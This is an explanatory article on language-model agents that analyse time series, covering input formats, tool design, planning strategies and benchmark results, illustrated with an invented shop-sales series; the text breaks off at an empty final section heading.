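# Language-model agents for time series data: tools, reasoning and reliability

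## What a time series agent is and what it is asked to do

A time series agent is a system in which a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, chooses some of the steps in analyzing data recorded over time. Analysts have done this kind of work with statistical software for decades, but they chose each step themselves. A shop owner might ask an agent why sales went up last month, or a power grid operator might ask what to switch off before a line overloads. The agent receives timestamped measurements, calls other programs to query or model them, reads the results, and chooses an answer or an action.

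### Time series, and one to practise on

A time series is a record of one or more quantities in order of time. A *trend* is a long-term rise or fall in the series. Rob Hyndman's *Forecasting in R* defines *seasonality* as a periodic pattern that comes from the calendar, such as the day of the week or the month. *Noise* is variation with no usable pattern. A *level shift* is a lasting jump in the average, and an *anomaly* is a value, or a run of values, that is unexpected given the rest of the series.

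The additive model is the usual way to combine the first three. Teaching material from Freie Universität Berlin writes it as y(t) = T(t) + S(t) + R(t), where T is the trend together with any slow cycles, S is the seasonal part, and R is the remainder, which includes the noise. A multiplicative version multiplies the three parts instead.

The *shop series* is an invented example: four weeks of daily sales at a shop that does not exist.

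| | Mon | Tue | Wed | Thu | Fri | Sat | Sun | Week's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weeks 1 and 2 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 120 | 160 | 140 | 820 |
| Weeks 3 and 4 | 120 | 120 | 120 | 120 | 140 | 180 | 160 | 960 |

The series has a weekly seasonal pattern, with sales highest on Saturday, and one level shift, which adds 20 sales a day from the Monday of week 3. Unlike real shop sales, it has no noise or anomalies. The additive model fits because Saturday's sales stay 60 above Monday's after the shift. If the same rise in the weekly total had been multiplicative, Monday's sales would have risen to about 117 and Saturday's to about 187.

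Even data this clean can be misread. The best straight line through the four weekly totals rises by 56 a week and gives 1,030 for week 5. An analyst who sees one lasting jump and expects the new level to hold predicts 960. A seven-day moving average, a common way to remove a weekly pattern, makes the two readings harder to tell apart because it spreads the jump over a week, so it looks like a gradual rise. Somebody has to notice that both readings are possible, think of a comparison that would distinguish them, and make it. An agent takes over these decisions.

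### The language model, the tool call and the loop

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict the next *token* from the tokens before it. A token is a chunk of text, such as a word, part of a word or a few digits. The model writes by predicting a token, adding it to the text and predicting again, so it cannot open a database or run a regression on its own. It can have other software do these things through a *tool call*, which is a request written in an agreed format, such as the name of a query function and two dates. The software around the model runs the function and adds the result to the text, and the model continues writing from there.

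*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) described the loop that many later agents follow. At each step the agent has a context, which is the list of everything it has observed and done so far, and it picks an action from a set A. *ReAct* enlarged that set to A ∪ L, where L is all of language. An action from L is called a *thought*. It doesn't affect the outside world or return an observation, but it is added to the context, where it can influence the next action. The agent repeats this cycle of thought, action and observation until the model picks the action that ends the run with an answer.

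Suppose a user asks whether sales in the shop series are growing. The model reasons that it needs weekly totals, so it queries the database and gets 820, 820, 960 and 960. It then reasons that this could be steady growth or a single jump, and that comparing each day's sales with those of the same weekday a week earlier would distinguish the two. It calls a tool to subtract the earlier value from the later one, and the differences are 0 throughout week 2, 20 throughout week 3 and 0 throughout week 4. The model answers that sales stepped up once and have been flat since. It chose the second call in response to the first result rather than following a fixed plan.

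Yao and colleagues tested the loop on questions about Wikipedia, using a Google model called PaLM-540B and three actions: search for a page, look up a string in it, and finish. On Fever, a set of claims to verify, the loop got 60.9% right, against 56.3% for the same model reasoning step by step without looking anything up. On HotpotQA, where each question needs two or more pages, the loop scored slightly lower, at 27.4% against 29.4%.

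In a sample of HotpotQA runs read by hand, invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of the failures when the model only reasoned, and for none of the loop's failures. Bad reasoning, which included getting stuck on the same step, caused 47% of the loop's failures, and searches that returned nothing useful caused another 23%. The test used PaLM, which is long out of date, and Wikipedia rather than time series, but an agent that looks up time series data will probably also invent less and depend more on looking in the right place.

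### Where the definition draws the line

*LLM Agents for Time-Series* (Chen, Qin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 47 systems, counts a system as an agent only if its language model "must make at least one decision that changes a multi-step time-series workflow". Such decisions include picking a tool, updating a memory, revising a hypothesis and coordinating stages. This definition excludes plenty of work that combines language models with time series, such as one-shot prompting, where the model gets the data once and answers once, and pipelines in which the model only encodes the data or explains the result afterwards. The survey also excludes general-purpose agents that were neither designed nor evaluated for time series.

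The weekday comparison above passes this test, but a program fails it if it always computes weekly totals, fits a line and then has a language model write a paragraph about the line, however good that paragraph is.

The exclusion of general-purpose agents is debatable. A general coding agent that receives the shop series as a file will write code, read the output and write more code in response, which satisfies the main clause of the definition. A survey needs a boundary, but this one means that the 47 systems don't include all the agents used on time series in practice.

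*A Survey of Reasoning and Agentic Systems in Time Series* (Chang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) covers a wider range of systems and sorts them by the structure of their reasoning. Its example is a monitored value that suddenly drops. A model that answers in one step labels the drop a system failure. A model that reasons in a chain identifies the drop, fetches the logs and then makes a judgement. A model that branches considers two explanations, a network fault and a scheduled task, checks each with outside tools and concludes that the drop was harmless. Chen and colleagues would not count the one-step model as an agent. They would count the other two only if the model itself chose to fetch the logs or raise the second explanation, rather than following steps a programmer had fixed beforehand.

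Agents also differ from two kinds of model that they can use as tools. One is the *time series foundation model*, which has learned from many series and forecasts new ones without retraining. Chronos-2, TimesFM-3.0 and TiRex-2 are current examples, all tested in *WhatIf-Bench* (2026). Such a model can forecast week 5 of the shop series, but it cannot find out what happened in week 3.

A *time series language model*, such as the one in *OpenTSLM TeeMoE* (2026), takes a series and text as input and answers questions about the series directly. It might well state that sales stepped up in week 3, but it would have to get that from the input alone, because it can't query a database or run a test.

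*WhatIf-Bench* also contains a borderline case. It gives Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 the history as four CSV files (plain-text tables) and requires a forecast in a fixed format. Models like these drive agents elsewhere, but here they can't choose their steps, so the set-up is one-shot prompting.

### Four families of task

Chen and colleagues group their 47 systems by the problem each one addresses. The right-hand column below shows each group's problem as a request about the shop.

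| Family | Systems | What comes out | A request about the shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting and reasoning | 14 | Future values, or an answer, explanation or label | How much will the shop sell in week 5? |
| Augmentation and synthesis | 6 | Extra data that keep the properties of the real data | Produce a hundred more plausible months, to train a model on |
| Anomaly detection and diagnosis | 8 | An alarm, or a cause | Wednesday's figure was 20. Is something broken, and what? |
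| Decision support | 19 | An action, plan or allocation | How much stock should the shop order for Saturday? |

Decision support is the largest family, but it is rather narrow. Nine of its 19 systems trade in financial markets, eight deal with road traffic and two with power grids, so trading and traffic make up more than a third of the whole survey. Trading and traffic are probably common because price histories are easy to get and traffic simulators already exist, so a researcher can score an agent's action without anyone carrying it out. Nine of the 19 systems rely on a simulator, solver or optimiser. Medicine and supply chains are missing partly because Chen and colleagues left out agents in those fields whose decisions did not rest directly on time series.

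Of the 47 systems in their table, 35 use two or more language models in distinct roles, and the other 12 use one. An *evidence log*, a stored record of intermediate results such as tool outputs, appears in 26. Six systems use no outside tools, which the definition allows because revising a hypothesis is enough to qualify.

None of this is evidence about what works, because Chen and colleagues drew their design advice from recurring patterns in the papers and ran no controlled experiments. Teams of models may be common in those papers only because they were fashionable to build in 2025. Many of the collected results also come from models of the GPT-4 generation, which are well behind those of late 2026.

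### Why numbers in time are hard for a text model

Language models learned mostly from prose and code, and they have trouble with a series of measurements, starting with how they read the numbers. In *Large Language Models Are Zero-Shot Time Series Forecasters*, Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2023) note that GPT-3's tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens, splits 42235630 into 422, 35 and 630. These chunks do not line up with thousands or millions, and changing a single digit can produce a completely different split, which makes arithmetic harder to learn.

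To fix this, they put a space between digits and a comma between time steps, so that the shop's first two days become "1 0 0 , 1 0 0" and every digit is its own token. This helped GPT-3 but hurt LLaMA-2, an open model from Meta, because its tokenizer already separates digits and the spaces only made the input longer and more unusual. The best way to format numbers therefore depends on the model.

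A time series can also be too long for a model's context. The shop series has 28 values, but a sensor that reports once a minute produces 525,600 a year. At three digits and a comma per value, with one token per character, that is about 2.1 million tokens. Gruver and colleagues had to cut the history of some of their longer series to fit the models of 2023. An agent's loop increases the number of tokens processed, because the model reads its context again at every call. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) counts input tokens over all the calls in a run because the total grows with the number of tool results that the model keeps in context.

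Values in a series also depend on their neighbours and on their place in the calendar. In the shop series, 120 is an ordinary value for a Friday in week 1 and for a Monday in week 3, but it would be alarming on a Saturday. Shuffling the 28 values would leave the average unchanged but remove the season and the jump. Gruver and colleagues found that GPT-3 could often continue a repeating pattern or a steady increase, but only sometimes the two together. GPT-4 was more consistent. A forecaster who knew of the jump in advance would need this combination for week 3, copying the values from week 2 and adding 20. Gruver and colleagues suspected that the models had too little computation per token to combine the two, and that writing out intermediate steps would help. An agent does roughly this when it hands the calculation to a tool.

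Finally, the data keep changing after the model is trained. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* reports that GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 both came out in September 2026, with training data that end in April and June respectively. Neither model has any information about a shop's August sales unless a person or a tool supplies it.

Researchers can use the gap to guard against testing models on outcomes that were in their training data. The evaluation period of *Forecast-Dojo* (2026), for example, begins on 1 March 2026, after the reported knowledge cutoff or checkpoint date of every model it covers. But fresh data do not remove the difficulty, because the process that generates them can also change. A method that learned weeks 1 and 2 of the shop series perfectly would still forecast 20 too low on every day of week 3.

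### From prompts to agents

Gruver and colleagues had the language model do the forecasting itself. An earlier method, PromptCast, asked for the forecast in English, for example by listing the last 95 values and asking for the next five. Gruver and colleagues instead rescaled the numbers, gave the model only the string of digits and had it continue the string, typically 20 times. They used the median of the continuations at each time step as the forecast and the spread as the uncertainty.

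The model assigns probabilities one digit at a time. If it gives 0.9 to a first digit of 1, then 0.5 to a 2 and 0.8 to a 0, the probability of 120 is 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.36, ignoring the chance that more digits follow. Unlike a bell curve, a distribution built this way can have two peaks or a long tail.

The tests covered 29 datasets in three benchmark collections. In each collection, GPT-3 or LLaMA-2 had the best or second-best average error, even though only the competing methods had been trained specifically on those datasets. Gruver and colleagues recognised that some of these public datasets might have been in the models' training data, but they also reported good performance on data too recent to have been included.

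The same paper had two less encouraging findings. GPT-4 forecast worse than GPT-3, although it is stronger at most tasks. Gruver and colleagues attributed this to its tokenizer and, more tentatively, to the training on human feedback that turns a raw model into a chatbot, which seems to make its estimates of uncertainty less reliable. GPT-4 also beat chance at identifying which of several functions had generated a series, but it was better at continuing the patterns than at naming them, which is a problem for anyone who wants an explanation along with a forecast.

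*Time-LLM* (2023) took a different approach in the same month. It left the language model unaltered and translated the series into representations closer to text, and it reported better accuracy than the leading forecasting methods. But in 2024, Tan and colleagues found that removing the language model from forecasters of this type often did not make the forecasts worse, and Merrill and colleagues found that language models answered questions about time series little better than chance.

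Agents address both problems by giving the language model less of the numerical work. The model plans, picks the tools and reads the results, while statistical programs and foundation models do the calculating. Of the systems in the survey by Chen and colleagues, which was last updated with a search in May 2026, 7 date from 2024, 31 from 2025 and 9 from 2026. They observe that agents have become competitive on recent forecasting leaderboards by using strong time series models, not by replacing them. By late 2026 the approach had its own benchmarks, including *CastWorld* (2026), which tests agents on forecasts that depend on context as well as past values. Companies had also adopted it. Salesforce, for example, has an agentic forecasting framework called Moirai Agent.

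## Giving the agent the data

An agent can only reason about the parts of a series that reach its language model. A developer can write the numbers into the prompt as text, or leave them in a table for the model to query with code, in which case the model receives only what the code prints. The developer can also draw the series as a chart, if the model accepts images, or pass it through a *trained encoder*, a neural network that turns measurements into the same kind of internal vectors that the language model uses for words. Many systems combine two of these methods.

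| Format | What the model loses | Input tokens | When it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits in the prompt | Little, until a long series needs cuts or rounding | Grow with every reading | Short series, and changes that are easy to see in the numbers |
| Table queried by code | Everything the code doesn't print | Depend on the printed output | Long series, and questions with a standard statistical test |
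| Chart | Exact values, and detail finer than a pixel | Fixed for a given image size | Questions about shape |
| Trained encoder | Often the scale, unless text supplies it | Few per series | Many questions of the kind it was trained on |

### Digits in the prompt

The shop series takes about 112 tokens to write out, at three digits and a comma per day, and the model gets every value. Real data usually take more because they have decimals, dates and several columns. *A Picture is Worth A Thousand Numbers* (2024) reports that each time point usually takes more than 12 tokens. In one of its datasets, a single sample took up to 60,000 tokens with GPT-4o, so a context of 128,000 tokens could hold only one worked example. Jalli, Prasanna and Choudhury (2026), in *A Picture is Worth a Thousand Tokens*, found that mobile network data written as text no longer fit in a context of that size once there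 were 24 indicators to monitor.

Rounding saves tokens but loses precision. Gruver and colleagues rescaled their series to save tokens on large values, and also kept only a fixed number of digits. *Continuity and Ordinality Matter* (2026) adds new tokens to the model's vocabulary, one for each possible rounded value. It divides every reading by the largest absolute value in the series, which puts them all between −1 and 1, and rounds to a chosen step ε. This takes ⌈2/ε⌉ + 1 tokens. With ε = 0.01 there are 201, and the shop series, whose largest value is 180, shrinks to 28 tokens with a step of 1.8 sales. The prompt also has to state figures such as the minimum, maximum and mean, because the new tokens are the same whether the shop's best day brought 180 sales or 180,000. The model has to learn the new tokens, so the method doesn't work with a commercial model used without further training.

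Giving the model the data as digits can also make its answers longer. *KairosVL* (2026) reports that commercial models often copied out large amounts of the data while reasoning, and sometimes exceeded the response length limit. Using code avoids this copying because the numbers stay in the table.

### Digits against code

*Can LLM Coding Agents Reason About Time Series?* (Rechtorík, Dušek and Kasner, 2026) gives the most direct comparison of the two. The paper tests two open models, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Alibaba's qwen3-next-80b, on the same questions in three set-ups. In the first, the model got the series as text and answered in one turn, with a limit on how much it could reason first. In the second, the series was stored in a Python table instead, and the model queried it with code in the usual agent loop, which also returned any error messages. In the third, the model had both the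 text and the code tool.

The questions came from two existing benchmarks. TimeSeriesExam has 746 multiple-choice questions about recognizing patterns, understanding noise, comparing two series, finding anomalies and judging whether one series helps to predict another. According to *TimeSeriesExamAgent* (Gwiazda, Cai and colleagues, 2026), time series experts helped to write more than 100 question templates, and each answer option has its own program that generates a random series for which that option is true. One template asks whether a series is *stationary*, which roughly means that its average and spread stay the same over time. For the answer "yes", the program builds a stationary series from simple parts such as sine waves and random processes, so the correct answer is known. The benchmark's makers then refined the set to favour questions that separate strong models from weak ones.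 All the series are synthetic, so a high score doesn't show that a model can handle missing readings or has any knowledge of hospitals or power grids.

TSFU (Time Series Feature Understanding) has 2,000 questions about features such as trend, seasonality, volatility and abrupt changes. In the original version, a model first had to determine whether a feature was present and then which kind it was. Rechtorík and colleagues merged the two steps by adding a "none of these" option. Random guessing scores 40.1% on TimeSeriesExam and 29.3% on TSFU.

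| Benchmark and model | Guessing | Digits | Code | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimeSeriesExam, gpt-oss-120b | 40.1% | 65.3% | 70.4% | 78.0% |
| TimeSeriesExam, qwen3-next-80b | 40.1% | 63.5% | 56.4% | 68.1% |
| TSFU, gpt-oss-120b | 29.3% | 55.6% | 63.0% | 65.6% |

There is no full TSFU result for qwen3-next-80b because it tended to reason at great length without giving an answer.

Giving the model both the numbers in its prompt and code access was best in every row. Code alone did not always help, although the paper concludes that code access "consistently improves accuracy". It lowered qwen3-next-80b's score by 7.1 points, which Rechtorík and colleagues attribute to weak coding. A developer who wants to save tokens by keeping the numbers out of the prompt should first check how well the model writes code.

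The gain from code for gpt-oss-120b may also be smaller than it looks. The model could reason for up to 30,000 tokens, after which it was prompted to answer at once. On TimeSeriesExam, it reached this limit on 26.8% of questions when it had only digits, 4.2% when it had only code, and 8.2% when it had both. It wrote an average of 13,340 tokens per question with only digits and 4,036 with only code. If its cut-off answers were no better than guesses, it got about 74.5% of the other questions right with digits, more than the 70.4% it scored with code. This estimate is generous to digits, since the questions that used up the limit were probably the hard ones.

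The token limit can't explain all of code's lead over digits on TSFU, where it cut off only 5.8% of the answers from digits. Even if more room would have turned every one of those from wrong to right, digits would have gained only 5.8 points, and code was ahead by 7.4. It also isn't clear that more room would have helped, since a limit of 30,000 tokens worked better than 40,000 in preliminary runs on TimeSeriesExam.

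How much code helped depended heavily on the type of question. On TSFU, code raised gpt-oss-120b's accuracy on stationarity from 28.0% to 46.0%, and on fat tails (extreme values more common than a bell curve predicts) from 69.0% to 86.5%. Both properties have standard tests that are tedious to work out by hand. Digits alone did better than code alone on anomalies, at 74.0% against 65.0%, and on abrupt changes, at 52.0% against 44.0%.

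The shop series suggests why. A model that reads the digits can see that Monday's sales were 100 in week 2 and 120 in week 3. A model that can only run code on the data has to pick a test for the jump before seeing the data. If that test ignores the weekly pattern, a shift of 20 may be hard to detect in a series that swings by 60 every week.

### What went wrong in each set-up

Rechtorík and colleagues also had a language model read every answer, with its reasoning and code, and fill in a questionnaire about any mistakes. The table gives the share of all answers, right or wrong, that had each problem.

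| Problem | Digits | Code | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsuitable strategy | 33% | 10% | 9% |
| Wrong method within a sound strategy | 7% | 24% | 19% |
| Misread results | 40% | 33% | 32% |
| Too little evidence for the answer | 47% | 30% | 25% |

Without code, the models mostly had to use simple arithmetic, even when the question required a statistical test. The judge found that 1,147 answers from digits used an unsuitable strategy, and 88% of them were wrong.

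With code, the models usually picked a reasonable strategy but got the details wrong, for example by setting an arbitrary threshold. In one case the agent had to determine how the period of a square wave changed. It looked for points where the series crossed zero, found none in the second half and concluded that the wave had stopped. The code ran without errors, but the pattern had changed in a way that zero crossings don't capture. The judge also marked 95% of the answers with a wrong method as misreadings of the result, so the models usually failed by trusting a number that didn't answer the question. Rechtorík and colleagues thought that an agent able to look at a chart might avoid some of these mistakes, but they didn't test one.

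Code that failed to run was less common, but the consequences were worse. One agent had to say whether two series were correlated, got only syntax errors, and decided to "assume that the correlation is positive". In the code-only set-up, about 6% of answers did not rely mainly on code, and their accuracy was 42.0%, close to chance, against 63.7% for the set-up as a whole. Around half of them were guesses from the wording of the question. A model that also had the digits could fall back on them and got 59.3% right when it didn't rely on code, which is a good reason to supply both.

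To check the judge, two authors labelled 36 examples by hand, and the judge matched 90.3% of their labels. The judge, gpt-oss-120b, was partly grading its own work, but a commercial model, gpt-5.4-mini, did almost as well on the same examples, at 89.3%. The two annotators often disagreed with each other about what counted as a mistake, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.565, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

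The 90.3% is probably too high as well, because Rechtorík and colleagues picked this judge for doing best of five on those same 36 examples. High agreement is also easy to reach when most problems are rare. For example, two people who each tick a box at random in 10% of cases will agree 82% of the time. The fall in unsuitable strategies from 33% to 10% is large enough to believe, but the one-point difference in misread results between code and both could easily be noise.

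Both models in this study were well behind the frontier by the time it appeared, and models that code better would probably make fewer of these mistakes. No one seems to have published a repeat of the study with the frontier models of 2026.

### Charts

*Twice Upon a Time* (Zisling, Nochumsohn and colleagues, 2026) tested a stronger model, the August 2025 version of GPT-5, on all 746 TimeSeriesExam questions without code. GPT-5 scored 72.4% from digits, 78.4% from a chart and 80.8% from both. Its score from the chart alone was about the same as gpt-oss-120b's score with digits and code, but the models and prompts both differed, so this comparison can't show whether charts or code help more.

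The chart helped most with patterns, where GPT-5 scored 78.2% from digits and 90.6% from the chart. Its scores were lower with the chart than with digits on anomalies (64.8% against 70.4%) and causality (43.1% against 55.6%).

Charts also lose exact values. On a separate test of single series, GPT-5 scored 0.887 from digits and 0.646 from charts on numerical questions about trends. When it only had to classify the trend, it did better with charts, scoring 0.732 compared with 0.512 from digits. A model looking at a chart of the shop series should easily notice the jump in week 3, but it might well read Monday's 120 as 115 or 125.

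Results on *TSRBench* (Yu, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a broader benchmark of 4,125 questions from 14 domains, are consistent with this. GPT-5 scored 55.5% when given the data as digits and 52.4% when given charts. It did better with charts on all four tasks that involve perceiving a pattern, and better with digits on numerical reasoning (72.2% against 64.0%). Of five chart resolutions from 10 to 400 pixels per inch, 100 worked best, so increasing the resolution is not a reliable way to recover the detail.

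The main advantage of a chart is that it takes the same number of tokens however long the series is. In the model that Zisling and colleagues built, a line plot takes 230 tokens. At four tokens per reading, digits take fewer tokens than a chart up to 57 readings, and a chart of the shop series would take twice as many tokens as the numbers. For long series, charts save many tokens. Jalli and colleagues cut input tokens by a factor of 3.6 to 10.4 with charts, depending on the model. *Plots Unlock Time-Series Understanding in Multimodal Models* (2024) estimates that asking GPT-4o to recognize an activity from sensor data, with five worked examples, costs $0.32 with the data as text and $0.032 with the data as 50 images.

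When a plot's size is fixed, a longer series puts more readings into each column of pixels. *KairosVL* uses images 5,400 pixels wide, which take up around 1,500 tokens. At that width, a year of readings taken every minute would put about 97 readings into each column, and a one-minute spike would show only if it rose above everything else in its column.

Some evidence also suggests that models make little use of the curve. In *CaTS-Bench* (2025), where models write captions for time series, adding a chart helped most models very little. Printing the values on the chart did help, mainly with maximums, minimums and means. Captioning is a different task from answering multiple-choice questions, and GPT-5's scores on patterns are hard to explain if it didn't use the shape. Still, labelling the important points on a chart takes little effort and is probably worth doing.

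### Trained encoders

Time series language models such as ChatTS cut the series into short patches and turn each patch into a vector, which takes far fewer tokens than writing out the digits. Most first rescale each series to a standard range and include the original scale as text in the model's input. The scale is lost if that text is missing or the model fails to use it.

Zisling and colleagues cut a series into overlapping windows, place the windows side by side as the columns of an image, and rescale the image's values to run from 0 to 1. Rescaling removes the series' original level and scale, so replacing every value x with ax + b, for any positive a, gives the same image. The shop series would look the same if the shop sold ten times as much, or 50 more items every day. This makes it easier to learn shapes that recur at different scales, but the image doesn't show how many items to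 order for Saturday. They therefore pair it with an ordinary line plot.

Encoders do best on questions like those in their training. On TimeSeriesExam, ChatTS scored 57.0%, while GPT-5 scored 72.4% when given the series as digits. But ChatTS beat GPT-5 on numerical questions from the test set that ChatTS's developers released, even when GPT-5 had both digits and a chart. The scores were 0.788 to 0.731 on single series and 0.787 to 0.627 on several series at once. Zisling and colleagues' model scored 89.9% on TimeSeriesExam, more than GPT-5, but its training included 20,640 questions from a modified copy of the program that generates that benchmark, so the test questions were similar in style to its training questions, although the series were new.

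A good score also doesn't guarantee that the model used the series. *Do Time-Series QA Systems Read the Time Series?* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) reports that ChatTS kept almost all of its accuracy on pattern recognition when the data was removed.

An encoder makes sense for an organization that has many similar series, asks the same kinds of question about them and can afford the training. In *ARFBench* (2026), which covers software incidents, an experimental model that joined a time series foundation model to a model that reads images scored about as well as the top frontier models. An agent with more varied work could call an encoder model as one of its tools and check the answer against the numbers.

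### Combining formats

Digits and code worked well together, but adding a second format doesn't always help. On TSRBench, GPT-5 scored 55.6% with digits and charts and 55.5% with digits alone. Yu and colleagues found that models solved different questions with each format, so a model that used the better format for each question would have scored much higher. Models that received both mostly solved the questions they could already solve with one. On the causality questions in TimeSeriesExam, adding the chart lowered GPT-5's score from 55.6% to 41.7%.

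Yu and colleagues also tried adding a long list of computed statistics to every prompt, including averages, trend measures, change points and outliers. This raised overall accuracy by only 0.5 to 1.2 points in the three models they tested. GPT-5 gained 14 points on questions that involve applying a given rule to the data, but did worse on several other tasks. Most of the statistics were presumably irrelevant to any one question, and the models couldn't choose which ones they got, whereas an agent with a code tool can compute just the ones it needs.

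Using the formats one after another may be better. The system in *Do the Numbers Match the Plot?* (2026) computes a statistic, draws a chart to check whether the shape of the data changes what the statistic means, and then keeps, qualifies or reconsiders its wording, as a careful analyst would. This process is aimed at the kind of mistake the agent made with the square wave. The evidence is thin so far because it comes from a single model judge.

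An agent with a code tool can draw charts, but it has to open them to see what they show. *TraceBench* (2026) therefore counts the plots an agent makes separately from the plots it inspects. An agent that prints the whole table still puts every digit into its context, and *TraceBench* also estimates how much of the context is console output.

The 28 values in the shop series take so few tokens that it makes sense to put them all in the prompt and load them into a table as well. For a year of readings taken every minute, the developer could leave the full series in the table and put each day's minimum and maximum in the prompt, which would take about 2,900 tokens at four tokens per value. Daily averages would take half as many tokens, but they would hide a spike that lasted one minute.

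## Choosing the tools and the way the agent plans

An agent that keeps its series in a table needs tools to extract information from it. The developer has to decide which tools to offer, how to describe them, and whether the model plans all its calls at the start or chooses each one after reading the previous result.

### Five families of tool

Chen and colleagues divide the tools in their 47 systems into five families. The table shows how many systems use each family, with an example call for the shop. Every output has a *type*, a form agreed in advance, such as a list of whole numbers, so another tool can take it directly as input.

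| Family | Systems | A call for the shop | What comes back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data access | 9 | `get_sales(days=1–28)` | 28 rows, each with a date and a whole number |
| Search and retrieval | 9 | `search_news("street closures", weeks=2–3)` | A list of items, each with a date, title and source |
| Data processing | 28 | `total(sales, per="week")` | Four whole numbers: 820, 820, 960, 960 |
| Statistical and learned models | 21 | `find_change(weekly_totals, changes=1)` | One position: after week 2 |
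| Simulators, solvers and optimisers | 10 | `simulate_stock(order=200, day="Saturday")` | Two numbers: expected unsold items, and the probability of running out |

Many systems use more than one family of tools. An agent needs data access, some processing and perhaps a statistical model to find out whether the shop's sales are growing. It probably also needs search to find out why they grew, since a competitor's closure isn't recorded in the 28 numbers.

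### What a tool description must state

A model usually can't see the code behind a tool, so it has to choose by the description in its prompt. Ye, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *TS-Reasoner*, describe their forecasting tool by its types. The input is an array with one row per time step and one column per variable, a whole number of steps to forecast, and the name of one of six forecasting models. The output is an array of predicted values with the same columns. This is enough to connect the tool to others, but it doesn't explain what the numbers mean. A description for time series should also cover at least these points:

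- Units. A limit in megawatts is useless for checking a series in kilowatts.
- Time zone. If a New York shop's till records time in UTC, a sale at 9 p.m. on Sunday has a Monday timestamp, and the weekly pattern blurs.
- Sampling rate. A request for 72 steps covers three days of hourly temperatures, but more than ten weeks of the shop series.
- Gaps. If the shop closes one Monday, the table might contain a zero, an empty cell or no row at all. A tool that counts seven rows as a week will start every later week a day late if the row is missing.
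- Assumptions. One of Ye and colleagues' tools fits a bell curve to its input and returns the value three standard deviations from the mean. On the raw shop series, the limits would be about 53 and 201, so a Saturday with only 100 sales would pass as normal.

The arguments of a tool call also need care. In *TimeART*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) built an agent with 21 tools, including an anomaly detector whose threshold selects a share of the readings if it is below 1 and a number of readings if it is 1 or more. When a user asked for the three most extreme points, the model set the threshold to 0.3 instead of 3 and got 30% of the series. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the model misreading the documentation, which is fair, but separate arguments for the share and the number would have prevented the mistake.

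In another of their sample runs, the model calls a tool to average positions 312 to 336 and then positions 0 to 24. The first average comes from the past temperatures and the second from the forecast, but neither call names its series, a problem that would be hard to find afterwards. In a third run, a call for two change points returns three positions, 4, 19 and 23. The series has 24 readings, numbered from 0, so position 23 is probably an end marker.

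A longer list of tools can make choosing harder. Wu and colleagues tested Qwen3 8B, a small open model from Alibaba, on TimeMQA, a set of questions about time series. It scored 43.5% with five tools and 40.3% with all 21. The drop is small, but a developer using a small model without further training should probably start with a few tools and add others when a task needs them.

### Planning everything, one step at a time, or in code

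A model can write out the whole sequence of tool calls before any of them runs, or it can make one call, read the result and choose the next, as in the *ReAct* loop. It can also write its own code instead of choosing from a list of tools. Coding agents usually work in a loop too, but each step can contain any calculation the model can program.

TS-Reasoner plans everything in advance. GPT-4o receives the question x and a context C, which contains the tool definitions and worked examples. On attempt i, it writes a plan Rⁱ = [f₁, f₂, …, fₙ], where each f is one of 57 tools, which Ye and colleagues call operators. An ordinary program then runs the plan. If a step fails, GPT-4o receives the error message and its old plan and writes a complete new plan, up to a fixed number of attempts.

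In one of the worked examples, the agent looks for extreme weather in hourly temperatures, given some normal data from the same region. Its four-step plan is to score how unusual each reading in the normal data is, calculate a threshold from those scores, score the new data, and mark the hours above the threshold. A person could read and approve this plan before it runs.

Forecasts get a further check, in which the system holds back the last 10% of the known history and measures the forecast's average percentage error on it. The language model can then try a different forecasting model. The system also stores the plans it has tried so that it doesn't evaluate the same one twice.

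Ye and colleagues tested all this on about 500 questions of their own. Most of the forecasting questions concern electricity load, and all of them required the forecast to stay within a limit, such as a maximum load or a maximum change from one step to the next. A forecast counted as successful if it had the right shape, stayed within the limit and had an average error of no more than 100%. Some questions supplied related data such as weather, and others left the system to find it. The errors below are averages over the four kinds of limit and cover only successful forecasts.

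| System | Success, related data supplied | Error | Success, no related data | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TS-Reasoner (GPT-4o) | 98.6% | 6.2% | 92.5% | 10.3% |
| GPT-4o with code | 81.9% | 8.2% | 73.8% | 22.2% |
| o1 with code | 89.2% | 8.6% | 70.0% | 15.2% |
| DeepSeek with code | 87.5% | 12.1% | 83.8% | 18.2% |
| GPT-4o in a ReAct loop | 90.6% | 8.0% | 58.8% | 28.8% |
| ARIMA, a standard statistical model | 80.0% | 21.4% | 96.3% | 15.2% |

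The fairest comparison is between TS-Reasoner and GPT-4o with code, because both use the same language model and get error messages. Ready-made tools helped a lot in that comparison. The table can't show that planning in advance beats choosing one step at a time, because the ReAct agent got no error messages. On questions without related data, 33.8% of its attempts failed because of execution errors. ARIMA succeeded more often than TS-Reasoner on those questions, although its forecasts were less accurate.

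Ye and colleagues tested the system with parts removed. Replacing the tools with free-form code lowered the success rate from 92.5% to 73.8%, while removing all feedback lowered it only to 90.0%. Feedback therefore mattered much less than the tools, although Ye and colleagues call its role critical. The paper labels one of these tests as using related data, but the numbers match the results for questions without related data.

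One of the 57 tools lets GPT-4o write a Python function to adjust a forecast to meet the limit. Without this tool, the success rate fell to 65.0%, and for limits on the change per step it fell from 85% to 15%. The system therefore depended on free code, which it otherwise avoids. Without the retrieval tools, the error rose from 10.3% to 15.0%, almost the same as ARIMA's, so TS-Reasoner's better accuracy apparently came from looking up related data. A developer who copies this design should limit the dates that a retrieval tool can return, or the agent could look up values from the forecast period.

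A plan that runs can still give a poor answer. TS-Reasoner had a 98% success rate on forecasts of stock volatility, which were not among the worked examples, but its average error was 62%.

The choice of language model made little difference. The average success rate across the tasks was 94.3% with Llama 3.1 70B, a weaker open model, and 94.8% with GPT-4o. Planning was cheap because GPT-4o wrote an average of 63 tokens per turn. At the prices that Ye and colleagues list, five turns cost between five and six cents, not the $0.50 they give because of an arithmetic error.

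### A trace on the shop series

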